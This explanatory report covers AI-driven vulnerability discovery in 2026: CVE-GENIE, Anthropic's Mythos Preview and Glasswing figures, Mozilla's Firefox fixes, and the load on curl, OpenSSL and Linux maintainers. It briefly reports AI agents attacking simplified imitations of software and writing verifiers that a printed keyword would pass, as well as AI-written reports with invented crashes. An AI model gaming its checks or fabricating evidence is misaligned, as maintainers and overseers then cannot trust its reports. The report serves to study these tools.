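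CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025. Ullah and colleagues put the average cost at $2.77 per CVE. If that figure covers all 841, each success cost about $5.44. They cite an earlier study in which 43 people spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws, almost ten hours per flaw. CVE-GENIE's success rate was 72.8% for libraries, 44.6% for web applications and 17.6% for desktop programs. It can only use a command line, which rules out many flaws that require someone to click through a page.

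These totals are less certain than a count of sanitizer crashes, because AI agents also built the test environment and wrote the verifiers. When a project was hard to install, an agent sometimes built a simplified imitation and attacked that instead. A successful attack on an imitation does not show that the real software is vulnerable.

Ullah and colleagues tested how much the critics helped by removing them and rerunning 15 CVEs that the full system could reproduce consistently. Only eight reproductions were valid. The 47% increase in false ones matches the other seven of the 15. The critics are language models too, so they can be wrong. A maintainer can avoid this particular problem by running the PoC on a copy of the software from the project's own repository.

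The verifiers needed checking as well. One CVE concerned sqlparse, a Python library that failed with a "RecursionError" on deeply nested input. The first verifier searched the output for the word "RecursionError", so a script that just printed the word would have passed. After criticism, the agent wrote a version that checked whether an affected release of sqlparse was installed and whether the error came from the library's code.

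### What replaces the crash

A flaw that causes no crash needs some other visible result. The checks below are harmless on a test system and can run automatically once someone has written them:

| Flaw | Preparation | Evidence | Rule behind the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | Put a new random string in a private file | The PoC outputs the string | Outsiders must not read this file |
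| Missing permission check | Create a record that belongs to one user | The record disappears after a stranger's request | Only the owner may delete it |
| Login bypass | Put a random string on a members' page | A visitor without a password receives the string | The page requires a login |
| Forged certificate | Trust one test authority | The program accepts a certificate that the authority never signed | The program must reject it |

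A planted secret is convincing because it is so hard to guess. The chance of guessing a random 128-bit string is 1 in 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. But the PoC must have no way to obtain the string without exploiting the flaw, such as by reading the verifier's code. CVE-GENIE's verifiers also print a secret-looking string, but it is always the same one, and they print it after deciding that the PoC worked, so the evidence has to come from whatever they checked.

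One of CVE-GENIE's better checks tested a flaw in lunary, a web application that let anyone delete a dataset without logging in. The verifier created a dataset in the application's real database, ran the PoC without a login, and checked whether the dataset was gone from the database. An agent had earlier taken the server's "success" reply as confirmation of the flaw, but the agent's request used a randomly generated dataset ID, so the reply didn't show that the server had deleted anything.

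A certificate is used to verify a website's identity, and a program should accept one only if an authority it trusts has signed it. The evidence for this kind of flaw is that the program accepts a forged certificate. The test should also confirm that the program rejects an ordinary invalid certificate, because otherwise certificate checking might simply have been switched off. If a repaired version exists, it should reject the forged certificate and still accept a genuine one, so the before-and-after comparison works here too.

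### Writing down what is forbidden

Rules about permission, unlike a sanitizer's rules, depend on what the software is for. A stranger who deletes a page from a company's website has broken in, but on a wiki the same person may be an ordinary editor. No general tool can distinguish the two cases from the deletion alone.

For a known flaw, the catalogue entry and the fix usually make the rule clear. Lunary's developers, for example, added a permission check and let users delete only datasets in their own project, which leaves little doubt about what they meant to forbid. A new flaw may break a rule that nobody wrote down. The finder then has to infer the rule from the documentation, the code and how people use the software, and an AI agent may infer one the developers never intended.

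If the same agent writes the PoC and the verifier, a successful rerun confirms only that the program broke the verifier's rule. The maintainer still has to read the verifier and decide whether the rule is right. That may take a minute if the flaw lets any stranger delete a dataset. It can take much longer if a program accepts requests without a password from other machines on the same network, because one user may consider that a security hole and another may rely on it.

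## Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview: thousands of confirmed flaws, few of them patched

In 2026, AI models produced findings far faster than people could examine them, even though a maintainer may be able to judge one finding in a minute. The most detailed public record comes from Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models. By 2 November 2026, its models had listed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers and knew of patches for 629.

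Claude Mythos Preview is the best known of these models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to it through a programme called Project Glasswing. It withheld the model from the public because it thought no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software within a month. Outsiders can't check that number. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own code without leaving a trace in Anthropic's public records, so outsiders can measure only the open-source findings.

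### From scan to patch

Anthropic (2026) explains the process and publishes the counts on an online dashboard. The first steps are automatic. Claude searches a project's code, adds each suspected flaw to a list of candidates and estimates its severity. It can also test the flaws it suspects. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview worked at Cloudflare, one of the Glasswing partners. The model wrote a PoC, ran it in an isolated environment and revised its explanation if the result did not fit it.

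People at six outside security firms then review the candidates, prioritizing those of high or critical severity. They reproduce each problem, decide whether it is real and rate its severity again. Someone also has to check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report for the maintainers.

Anthropic also sends some findings straight to maintainers without this review, in many cases because the maintainers asked for them. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports maintainers received (63%) had gone out this way, so most had not been independently checked.

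On both routes, the report is private at first, and the maintainers are responsible for designing, testing and releasing the patch. Anthropic then uses Claude to look for patches that projects have released without announcing them.

One finding that went through the whole process was CVE-2026-5194, a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL. Mythos Preview built a working attack that forged certificates, which an attacker could have used to set up a fake bank website that looked legitimate. The wolfSSL developers have since fixed the flaw.

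### What the reviewers confirmed

By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from the outside firms, had examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and of high or critical severity. They rated the other 493 real flaws as less severe than the model had.

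Anthropic concluded that the 6,202 candidates probably included nearly 3,900 real flaws of high or critical severity (62.4%). This assumes that the unreviewed candidates would be confirmed at the same rate as the reviewed ones. The security company Echo doubts this, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). The reviewers probably did not receive a random sample, so the confirmation rate may apply only to the best candidates. In November, 31,590 candidates still had no outside review. They would include about 29,800 real flaws at the reviewed candidates' rate of 94.2%, but about 15,800 if only half were real.

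A later test somewhat supports the higher estimate. Testers examined 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version of OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that only one was invalid. Another 11 were real but duplicated known problems or other findings, leaving 85 (88%) that met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure.

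Anthropic's rate of true positives includes such duplicates, so marking a finding as a duplicate does not lower the rate. It also includes real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the faulty code is hard to reach in practice. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the findings it has reported or plans to report, and by November it had marked 1,654 of the 7,349 entries as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, questions in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) how the reported rate could meanwhile have risen from 90.8% to 94.2%.

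The duplicates don't contradict the rate, but they make it a poor guide to how useful the reports are, because more than a fifth of the ledger's entries are flaws that somebody had already recorded. The withdrawn entries are harder to reconcile with the rate, since Anthropic can withdraw a finding at any stage.

### Reports and patches from May to November

The following counts cover flaws of every severity. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* reproduces the May figures, and the November figures come from the dashboard.

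| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8% of reviewed) | 6,009 (94.2% of reviewed) |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 (90.9% of reports) | 3,635 (71.5% of reports) |
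| Known to be patched | 97 (6.1% of reports) | 629 (12.4% of reports) |

The number of reported flaws without a known patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458, even though the share with a known patch doubled. In the 164 days between the two dates, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and learned of about three patches a day.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. First, most reports were recent, and maintainers had 90 days before publication. Second, Anthropic was probably undercounting patches. Third, the reports were adding to the workload of already overworked maintainers.

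The first reason was much weaker by November, when all 1,596 reports from May were more than five months old. Even if all 629 known patches were for flaws in that group, 967 of the 1,596 (61%) would still have had no known patch. Some of the reports were probably wrong or described flaws that the maintainers chose not to fix, especially since 1,129 of the 1,596 had gone out without review, but such reports are very unlikely to account for all 967.

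Review was also a bottleneck. Between May and November, the firms examined about 27 candidates a day, while Anthropic's models added about 91. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the company as still "bottlenecked on our human capacity". Even confirmed flaws may have to wait to be reported. In May, Anthropic had 827 of high or critical severity that it had not yet sent to anyone.

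In June, VulnCheck researcher Garrity (2026) estimated in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that reporting all the candidates would take about 2.4 years at the pace of the first two months. Garrity noted that many candidates might not survive review. At the average pace from May to November, reporting the 32,879 candidates left in November would take more than four years.

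### What the count of patches includes

The 629 patches are best understood as a lower bound on the number of repaired flaws. Maintainers don't have to tell Anthropic about a repair or publish an advisory, which is a public notice of a vulnerability and its fix. If they do neither, Anthropic has to find the repair itself. The count also leaves out the flaws that the Glasswing partners have repaired in their own products.

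Some of the repairs, however, did not result from the programme. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Presumably the maintainers or other researchers had discovered these independently while the findings waited in Anthropic's queue.

The ledger also lists fewer fixes than the dashboard, with 217 compared with 629 in November. Some delay is normal, because Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before it publishes full details. But the dashboard had already counted 421 patches when Garrity compared the two in early September, and by 2 November, more than 45 days later, the ledger had gained only 15 fixes. Garrity had noticed that Anthropic updated the ledger rarely and in bulk, so it is probably out of date, and using 217 as the number of repairs makes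 the programme look worse than it is.

Outsiders have few ways to settle the matter. For most findings, the ledger shows only a hash of the details, which people can later use to check that Anthropic has not altered them. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained about the secrecy when few details were public. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he wrote that something about the data seemed "fishy" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. By November, the public could look up the advisories for about a hundred CVEs, but it still had to trust Anthropic for the total of 629.

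### From the project's patch to the user's machine

Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as "patched upstream" once the original project has released a fix, even if users have not installed it. As with SQLite, many users get the code through other products, such as the packages that Linux distributions build from it. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* reports that a single flaw in the image-processing software ImageMagick can affect 18 or more such packages, each of which may need its own update.

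Large organisations also test a patch before they install it, because it can break something else. A stricter check on input, for example, may reject files that the old version accepted. Testing commonly takes two to six weeks for ordinary software packages and longer for encryption or embedded devices. The security company Tuskira estimates that a large organisation installs the fix three to five months after a flaw is privately reported. This estimate depends on assumptions about each step, so it is less reliable than a measurement on real machines. After the patch is published but before it is installed, attackers can study it to learn about the flaw.

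Sometimes a fix never reaches the version people use. Projects usually fix a flaw in the development version first and then have to copy the fix to the releases they still support, which is called backporting. In an interview, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), the Orca Security researcher described searching for fixes that had not been copied to the latest release. He reported thousands of results, including some in well-known projects. Most projects rely on a person to backport fixes, and that person may forget. Attackers can then learn about the flaw from the public development history while it is still present in the release.

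Anthropic's definition requires a released fix, so a repair that exists only in the development version shouldn't be among the 629. But a fix in the newest release doesn't protect someone who uses an older release that is still supported. Neither the dashboard nor the ledger measures how many machines have received a fix.

### How well the severity ratings held up

Mythos Preview was better at finding real flaws than at judging how serious they were. Among the reports reviewed by May, almost a third of the real flaws that the model had rated high or critical turned out to be less serious (493 of 1,587). In April, Anthropic had reported better results from a smaller group, with contractors agreeing exactly with Claude's rating in about 90% of 198 reports they had reviewed by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*.

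Echo also took the 27 published findings that had CVE numbers and compared the model's severity ratings with those of the maintainers and with independent scores under CVSS, a standard system that rates severity from 0 to 10. Mythos Preview had rated eight of the flaws critical, 15 high and four medium. The other ratings were one critical, 16 high, eight medium and two low. Fourteen of the 27 ratings differed. The model's rating was too high in 13 of those cases and too low in the other, a flaw in the JSON-processing tool jq.

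Twenty-seven cases are too few for a precise error rate, but Garrity found the same tendency in the larger September ledger. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

The dashboard for November gives a more favourable result. It compares Claude's ratings with those of the outside firms for 1,868 findings:

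| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 56.3% |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 95.7% |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 90.8% |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 79.4% |

Claude and the firms gave the same rating in 88.0% of cases. The firms rated 65.4% of the flaws high, so a system that rated every flaw high would have agreed with them that often. Claude's critical ratings were the least reliable. The firms upheld only 170 of the 302, and these are the ratings a busy maintainer would look at first.

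The 88.0% is probably inflated as well. The table includes only findings in the ledger, and Anthropic gives priority to reporting severe flaws. If a firm downgrades a flaw, Anthropic may put off reporting it, which would keep the model's mistake out of the table. This could explain why the firms kept 96% of the high and critical ratings in the table at one of those two levels, compared with 69% among all real flaws reviewed by May. Claude's ratings may also have improved.

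The firms' severity ratings aren't final either. Maintainers often have their own rules for severity, so one project may treat a flaw as critical while another treats it as minor. The firms take some of these rules into account, and Anthropic says this is why their ratings tend to be lower than Claude's.

### What severity depends on

Two of Echo's cases show what the model overlooked. Companies use Temporal Server to run long sequences of tasks, and it separates groups of tasks into "namespaces". Mythos Preview reported that an attacker in one namespace could control tasks in another, and rated the flaw critical. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10, which is low. The attacker's namespace must already hold a privileged internal credential, and the attack works only on tasks the attacker knows about.

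The second case was a flaw in MinIO, a storage server. The model rated it critical, an outside firm rated it high, and MinIO's developers settled on medium. The flaw only lets an attacker read data, and exploiting it requires a login token with full rights over the storage system, so it is of little use to anyone who has that token.

A rerun would succeed in both cases if the tester prepared the required credential or token. It would confirm the flaw but would not show how an attacker might obtain that credential or token. That depends on how organisations install the software, whom they give access to and what other protections they use, and little of this is visible in the source code.

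A flaw can be even less severe for a single organisation. In an illustration from Tuskira, a company runs 1,200 copies of the web server nginx when a critical flaw becomes known. Some copies lack the faulty component, some have it turned off or use settings that avoid the flaw, and some can't be reached from the internet. Only three copies are exposed and need an emergency repair.

A working attack settles part of the question, and Mythos Preview is much better at building one than earlier models. Anthropic gave it 50 known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine, with five attempts at each. In 181 of the 250 attempts (72.4%), the model turned the crash into an attack that ran code of its choice. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, did this twice. Anthropic ran the test itself. It removed the browser's other layers of protection, so a success didn't mean that the attack would work against an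 ordinary copy of Firefox. A working attack also wouldn't have corrected the ratings for Temporal and MinIO, where the dispute was about what the attacker needed beforehand.

Garrity objects that the ledger gives each rating without the CVSS details behind it, such as whether the attacker needs an account. With those details, a maintainer could see which assumption was wrong and correct it without repeating the whole assessment.

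### How Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one release

Mozilla, which develops Firefox, repaired its flaws much faster. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes several stages of preparation.

Mozilla's security team had earlier asked models such as GPT-4 to look for flaws by reading risky code, but the models raised too many false alarms for this to be practical. In February 2026, Anthropic sent Mozilla reports of a first set of flaws. After fixing them, the team built its own system on top of the machines and software it already used for fuzzing. An agent had to write a test case and run it, so the system could discard any suspected flaw that the test failed to reproduce.

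The team began by using Claude Opus 4.6 to look for sandbox escapes, a difficult type of flaw. Firefox runs website content in a restricted process, the sandbox, so that an attacker who takes over this process still can't control the rest of the browser. The developers watched the first searches as they ran and adjusted the instructions, then ran many searches in parallel, each on a particular file. Even with Opus 4.6 they found many unknown flaws, and they could put Mythos Preview into the same system when it became available.

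Anthropic reports that the 271 flaws were more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla's developers attribute the increase to both the new model and improvements in their own methods between the two releases, but they don't estimate how much each contributed.

Some of the test cases were very small. One created an HTML table with more than 65,535 rows, too many for the 16-bit number Firefox used to store a layout value. Fuzzers had missed this flaw for years. The tests for sandbox escapes were more artificial. The agent could change Firefox's source code, as long as the changed code ran only inside the sandbox. This imitates an attacker who has already taken over the sandboxed process. Such a test can confirm that a way out of the sandbox exists, but a real attacker would first need another flaw to take over that process.

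After finding the flaws, Mozilla had to remove duplicates, assign each flaw to the right developer, review and test the patches, and prepare the releases. More than 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla mentions long days over several months. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The previous record was 76, in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose*. Outside researchers reported 41 of the 423. Besides the 271, Mozilla's staff found another 111, about a third of them with Mythos Preview.

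Mozilla also spent little time assessing severity. It rated 180 of the 271 flaws high, 80 moderate and 11 low. It generally doesn't try to build an attack before rating a flaw. If AddressSanitizer reports a dangerous type of memory error, Mozilla assumes a determined attacker could exploit it. This probably overrates some flaws, but a team that intends to fix them anyway loses less time by overrating a flaw than by investigating it at length. Mozilla's 180 high ratings are therefore not comparable with Anthropic's 1,094, for which reviewers assessed severity case by case.

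### What the contrast says about staffing

Mozilla's results suggest that a project can handle hundreds of AI findings in a short time if it has enough people who know the code. The 423 fixes averaged only about four for each of the 100 contributors, while a volunteer who maintains a library alone has nobody to share the work with.

In the first three weeks after Anthropic released a tool called Claude Security, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic thinks patching went faster than in open-source projects largely because the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a private exchange of reports.

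The comparison can't isolate the effect of staffing, however. Mozilla had direct access to the model, a system tailored to Firefox and years of experience with fuzzing, and it could decide when to search and for what. The other projects received outside reports at a time Anthropic chose. Any of these differences could have made Mozilla's repairs faster. Mozilla also doesn't report how many of the model's findings it rejected or how many hours the repairs took, so readers can't calculate the model's success rate or the average time per fix.

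Other projects also received fewer reports than the totals suggest. Anthropic's 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, an average of 7.5 each. Some projects received many more. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that curl had received 45 by November and rejected 19 of the first 34 it examined. But for most projects, the number of Anthropic's reports may be less of a problem than their arrival on top of everyone else's.

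### Requests for a slower pace

Several maintainers have told Anthropic that they are severely short of time, and some asked it to send fewer reports so that they could design patches for the ones they had. In May, Anthropic said that high and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Most of the reported flaws had no patch yet, so that average presumably covers only the flaws already fixed, which would tend to be those that take less time to fix.

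Anthropic now promises to agree on a sustainable pace with maintainers before it sends many findings to one project. It also tries to include a patch or a temporary protection with each report. Its newer service, OSS Scanner, sends projects that sign up findings that no human has reviewed. This moves the work of review from Anthropic to the maintainers, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

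The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, argued in June that AI companies should not use open-source projects as a testing ground or to win business customers. It said they should also publish more data and give maintainers more support.

Despite the requests for more time, Anthropic decided in November to shorten its deadlines. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that from January 2027, maintainers will have 30 days to fix a high or critical flaw before Anthropic makes it public, and 45 days for any other, down from 90 days for both. Google's Project Zero plans a similar but more gradual change, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026).

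Anthropic's reason is that a flaw no longer stays secret for long, because if one model can find it, another probably can too, and an attacker may be using that other model. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic's report, which lends this some support because it shows that other people were finding the same problems. Anthropic adds that models can now help write the patches.

A shorter deadline does not give a project more people, though. If a small project receives the average of 7.5 reports and fixes the flaws one at a time, taking two weeks for each, it will fix two within 30 days and need 15 weeks to fix them all. Anthropic allows exceptions, mainly for software that is hard to update and for flaws that can't be fixed without changing a technical standard. The new deadlines do not apply to findings that no person has reviewed.

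Some maintainers had already missed the old deadline. In November, Anthropic still had unpublished reports, more than 90 days old, of high- and critical-severity flaws. It gave the maintainers another 30 days, after which it planned to publish the reports.

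## curl, OpenSSL and Linux: what maintainers must decide

Open-source projects receive reports from Anthropic and from other companies, bounty hunters and hobbyists who run models on the same code, and the same few maintainers have to read them all. The most detailed account of this comes from curl, a tool and library for transferring data that runs in an estimated 30 billion installations. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, believes in publishing every report, including the wrong ones, once the team has dealt with it. Many of the reports curl received in 2025 described flaws that did not exist. By spring 2026, most described something real, and the team had more work than before.

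### A report with an invented crash

In May 2025, someone reported a "novel exploit" in curl's code for HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's transfer protocol. The report came through HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports and bounties. It named the curl version, explained how to set up the test, and included a proof of concept and debugger output. Stenberg said at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, that the function named in the report did not exist in curl, that the debugger session was fake, and that he had wasted far too much time on it (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

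In the October 2026 talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) examines what appears to be the same report. The crash does not happen either, and the processor values in the report are invented.

A rule that every report must include a PoC would not have stopped this one, because it had one. The debugger output was no better evidence, because a language model can write it as easily as the rest of the report. Running the PoC before anyone read the report would have helped more, because curl would not have crashed. But the maintainer's set-up could also have explained the lack of a crash, since an attack on HTTP/3 may need a special server and a curl build that supports the protocol. The missing function was a better clue, because searching the named version for it takes seconds and a different compiler or server can't explain its absence.

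### The end of curl's bounty

At FOSDEM, Stenberg estimated that one in six reports used to describe a real vulnerability, and that the share had fallen to one in 20 or 30. The team therefore had to examine three to five times as many reports to find each real flaw.

He suspected that people were doing it for the money. curl paid $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, and asking a model to find one cost almost nothing. He had tried milder remedies first. A form asked reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Anyone he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

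The curl bug bounty ended on 31 January 2026. Stenberg writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that it had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since April 2019, for which the project had paid more than $100,000.

It is hard to tell how much this helped. A few days later, Stenberg wrote that early data suggested it might make little difference. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) then wrote that far fewer reports were arriving. But curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, and he could not say which change was responsible. GitHub had no way to publish rejected reports or to discuss a report without the reporter seeing it, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

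The number of reports rose again, but this time most were accurate. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) quotes Stenberg saying in April that curl had "stopped getting AI slop security reports". Language models had also improved by then, so the end of the bounty probably explains only part of the improvement in reports.

Google still had the older problem in the autumn. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that Google's rewards programme for open-source vulnerabilities stopped accepting submissions on 1 October 2026, after a sharp increase in invalid and irrelevant reports, many of them apparently AI-generated. Google will reassess the programme in early 2027. The contrast with curl supports Stenberg's suspicion about money, but one person in his FOSDEM audience described a 600% increase in such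 reports at a project that had never offered a bounty.

### Accurate reports in large numbers

Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, wrote that reports were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate. The curl team confirmed one of that week's seven reports as a vulnerability. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of one of his posts, gives a confirmation rate of 15–16%, close to the old rate of one in six.

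The largest batch of reports came on 5 November, after curl had signed up for Anthropic's OSS Scanner. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes an automated email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a write-up and reproducer. Anthropic's analysis rated one medium and the other 44 low. After several days of work, the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong.

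41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, but only five (11%) identified a vulnerability. The 91% is close to the 94.2% in Anthropic's own figures, which also count bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The 11% is a better guide to the maintainers' work, since every vulnerability needs a CVE, a public advisory and a decision about when to release the fix. Part of the gap between 91% and 11% exists because curl had recently raised its requirements for calling something a low-severity vulnerability.

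Earlier in the year, about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports turned out to be ordinary bugs. Stenberg says invented reports have practically disappeared since spring, although all of the hundreds of reports received in recent months involved AI to some extent. Researchers evidently kept looking without the bounty, since by mid-November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as the bounty had paid for in nearly seven years.

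### One crash and six decisions

On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, CVE-2026-92392. It affects uploads over HTTP/2, which can carry several transfers on one connection. The library inside curl, libcurl, describes each transfer in a block of memory called an easy handle. A multi handle keeps track of all the transfers. An attack would work like this:

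1. A malicious server lets an upload begin and then makes curl pause it.
2. The server sends part of a response and cancels the transfer, but leaves the connection open.
3. libcurl drops the transfer but keeps one pointer to its easy handle by mistake.
4. The application releases the easy handle and then shuts down the multi handle.
5. During the shutdown, libcurl allocates memory for data from the server. If the attack works, this is the same memory that held the easy handle.
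6. libcurl follows the old pointer, finds the server's data there, and runs code at an address the server has chosen.

A crash like this leaves the maintainers with six questions, and a rerun helps with some of them:

| Question | What a rerun supplies | What people have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Does it reproduce? | The answer, if the program crashes | A working set-up |
| Is it already known? | Whether the newest code still crashes | A comparison with other open reports |
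| Does it break a promise the project makes? | Which memory rule the program broke | What the project promises its users |
| Can an attacker reach it? | One set-up in which the flaw appears | How common such set-ups are |
| Which versions does it affect? | Every version that crashes | A check of versions that don't |
| When should the project publish it? | Nothing | A judgement about the risks of waiting |

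Tong's report included a Docker image, a container in which anyone can reproduce the problem, and curl's security team confirmed the vulnerability within hours.

There was also little doubt that the flaw violated a security guarantee. No user expects a server to be able to run code on their machine, and curl's own command-line program can trigger the flaw, so a faulty test harness could not be the cause. Other cases are less clear. In May, Claude Mythos Preview produced a report on curl with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a blog post that quotes Stenberg's account, says the team needed several hours to reduce the five to one. Of the other four, three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described and one was an ordinary bug.

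A maintainer can change his mind about whether a bug is a vulnerability. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, first confirmed a vulnerability and then decided that it was "just a bug", though a PoC would have behaved the same way both times.

Many recent reports depend on combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. Stenberg wants to reject more of these, but he can't dismiss all minor vulnerabilities. The CVE programme allows appeals, so if curl refuses to give a genuine vulnerability a CVE number, someone else will assign one.

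#### Reach and affected versions

To exploit CVE-2026-92392, an attacker has to get the victim to upload about 135 kilobytes to a malicious server with a valid certificate. The program then has to allocate memory in a particular order, which varies with the Linux distribution, the libraries and the application. The attacker's code also has to fit into about 23 bytes. The maintainers considered a successful attack very unlikely and expected most attempts to end in a crash, so they rated the flaw high rather than critical. The Docker image can't show how likely an attack is to succeed on real machines, because it fixes the conditions that vary between them.

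A rerun is more useful for finding the affected versions. curl's August–September release, 8.22.0, was its 276th. Suppose that the newest release crashes and that the flaw has been present in every release since it first appeared. A developer can then test the release in the middle, discard half of the candidates and repeat. The number of tests needed is at most

⌈log₂ 276⌉ = 9.

The result is reliable only if the PoC crashes every affected version. An old release may not build with a modern compiler, or it may arrange memory so differently that the PoC does not work. Someone then has to read the old code. Flaws that don't cause a crash need a different test. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* describes one from March 2001 that could let a connection bypass authentication.

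#### Secrecy and the release date

The maintainers kept the details of CVE-2026-92392 secret until they released the fix on 14 October. Before then, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* only that a serious flaw would be disclosed, while Linux distributors and paying customers were to receive the details early. The team had shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six because of this flaw, but 29 days still passed between the report and the release, just within the 30 days that Anthropic will allow for serious flaws from January 2027.

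On 26 October, curl began handling low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public from the moment they are reported. Stenberg calls this a survival strategy. He hopes outsiders will help assess the reports and check the fixes, but accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit each flaw. The severity rating now also determines whether a flaw stays secret, and the reporter has to make the initial rating. Stenberg considers the risk of exposing a serious flaw small because reporters almost never understate severity. Anthropic's models have also overrated flaws far more often than they have underrated them.

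### Is the repair really the expensive part?

In his October talk, Stenberg said that assessing a report takes hours to days, with better reports taking longer, and that fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. This suggests that repair is not the most time-consuming step, at least in a project whose maintainers know the code well and have thousands of tests. They have often done most of the thinking needed for a fix while assessing the flaw.

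A maintainer of Netty, a networking library for Java, takes the opposite view. The Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 quotes the maintainer as saying that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck and that the hard part is fixing them in the little time maintainers have (*開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗*, 2026).

The two may be counting different things. Stenberg probably means only the code change, not the advisory, the list of affected versions or the release. A quick fix also has to wait until someone is free to write it. When Stenberg described the 45 reports from OSS Scanner, 11 of the bugs still had no fix.

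Neither maintainer disputes that searching for vulnerabilities is now cheap compared with reviewing the findings. Stenberg's talk cites an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times as much as the scan. The 30 minutes is an assumption, and Stenberg estimates that reviewing a finding in curl would take longer.

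### OpenSSL's inbox and the Linux security list

The OpenSSL project, which maintains an encryption library, says in an article for Infosecurity Magazine that its security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025, and has since received as many as 70 a month. Over 12 months, the project received just over 400 vulnerability reports, 43 of which led to a published CVE.

The other 90% took almost as much work. According to OpenSSL, showing that a flaw cannot be exploited is often harder than confirming that it can. If an average report took four hours, 70 reports a month would take 280 hours, almost the full working time of two engineers.

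Duplicate reports are a particular problem for the Linux kernel. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in May 2026 Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator, called the project's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers were finding the same flaws with the same AI tools.

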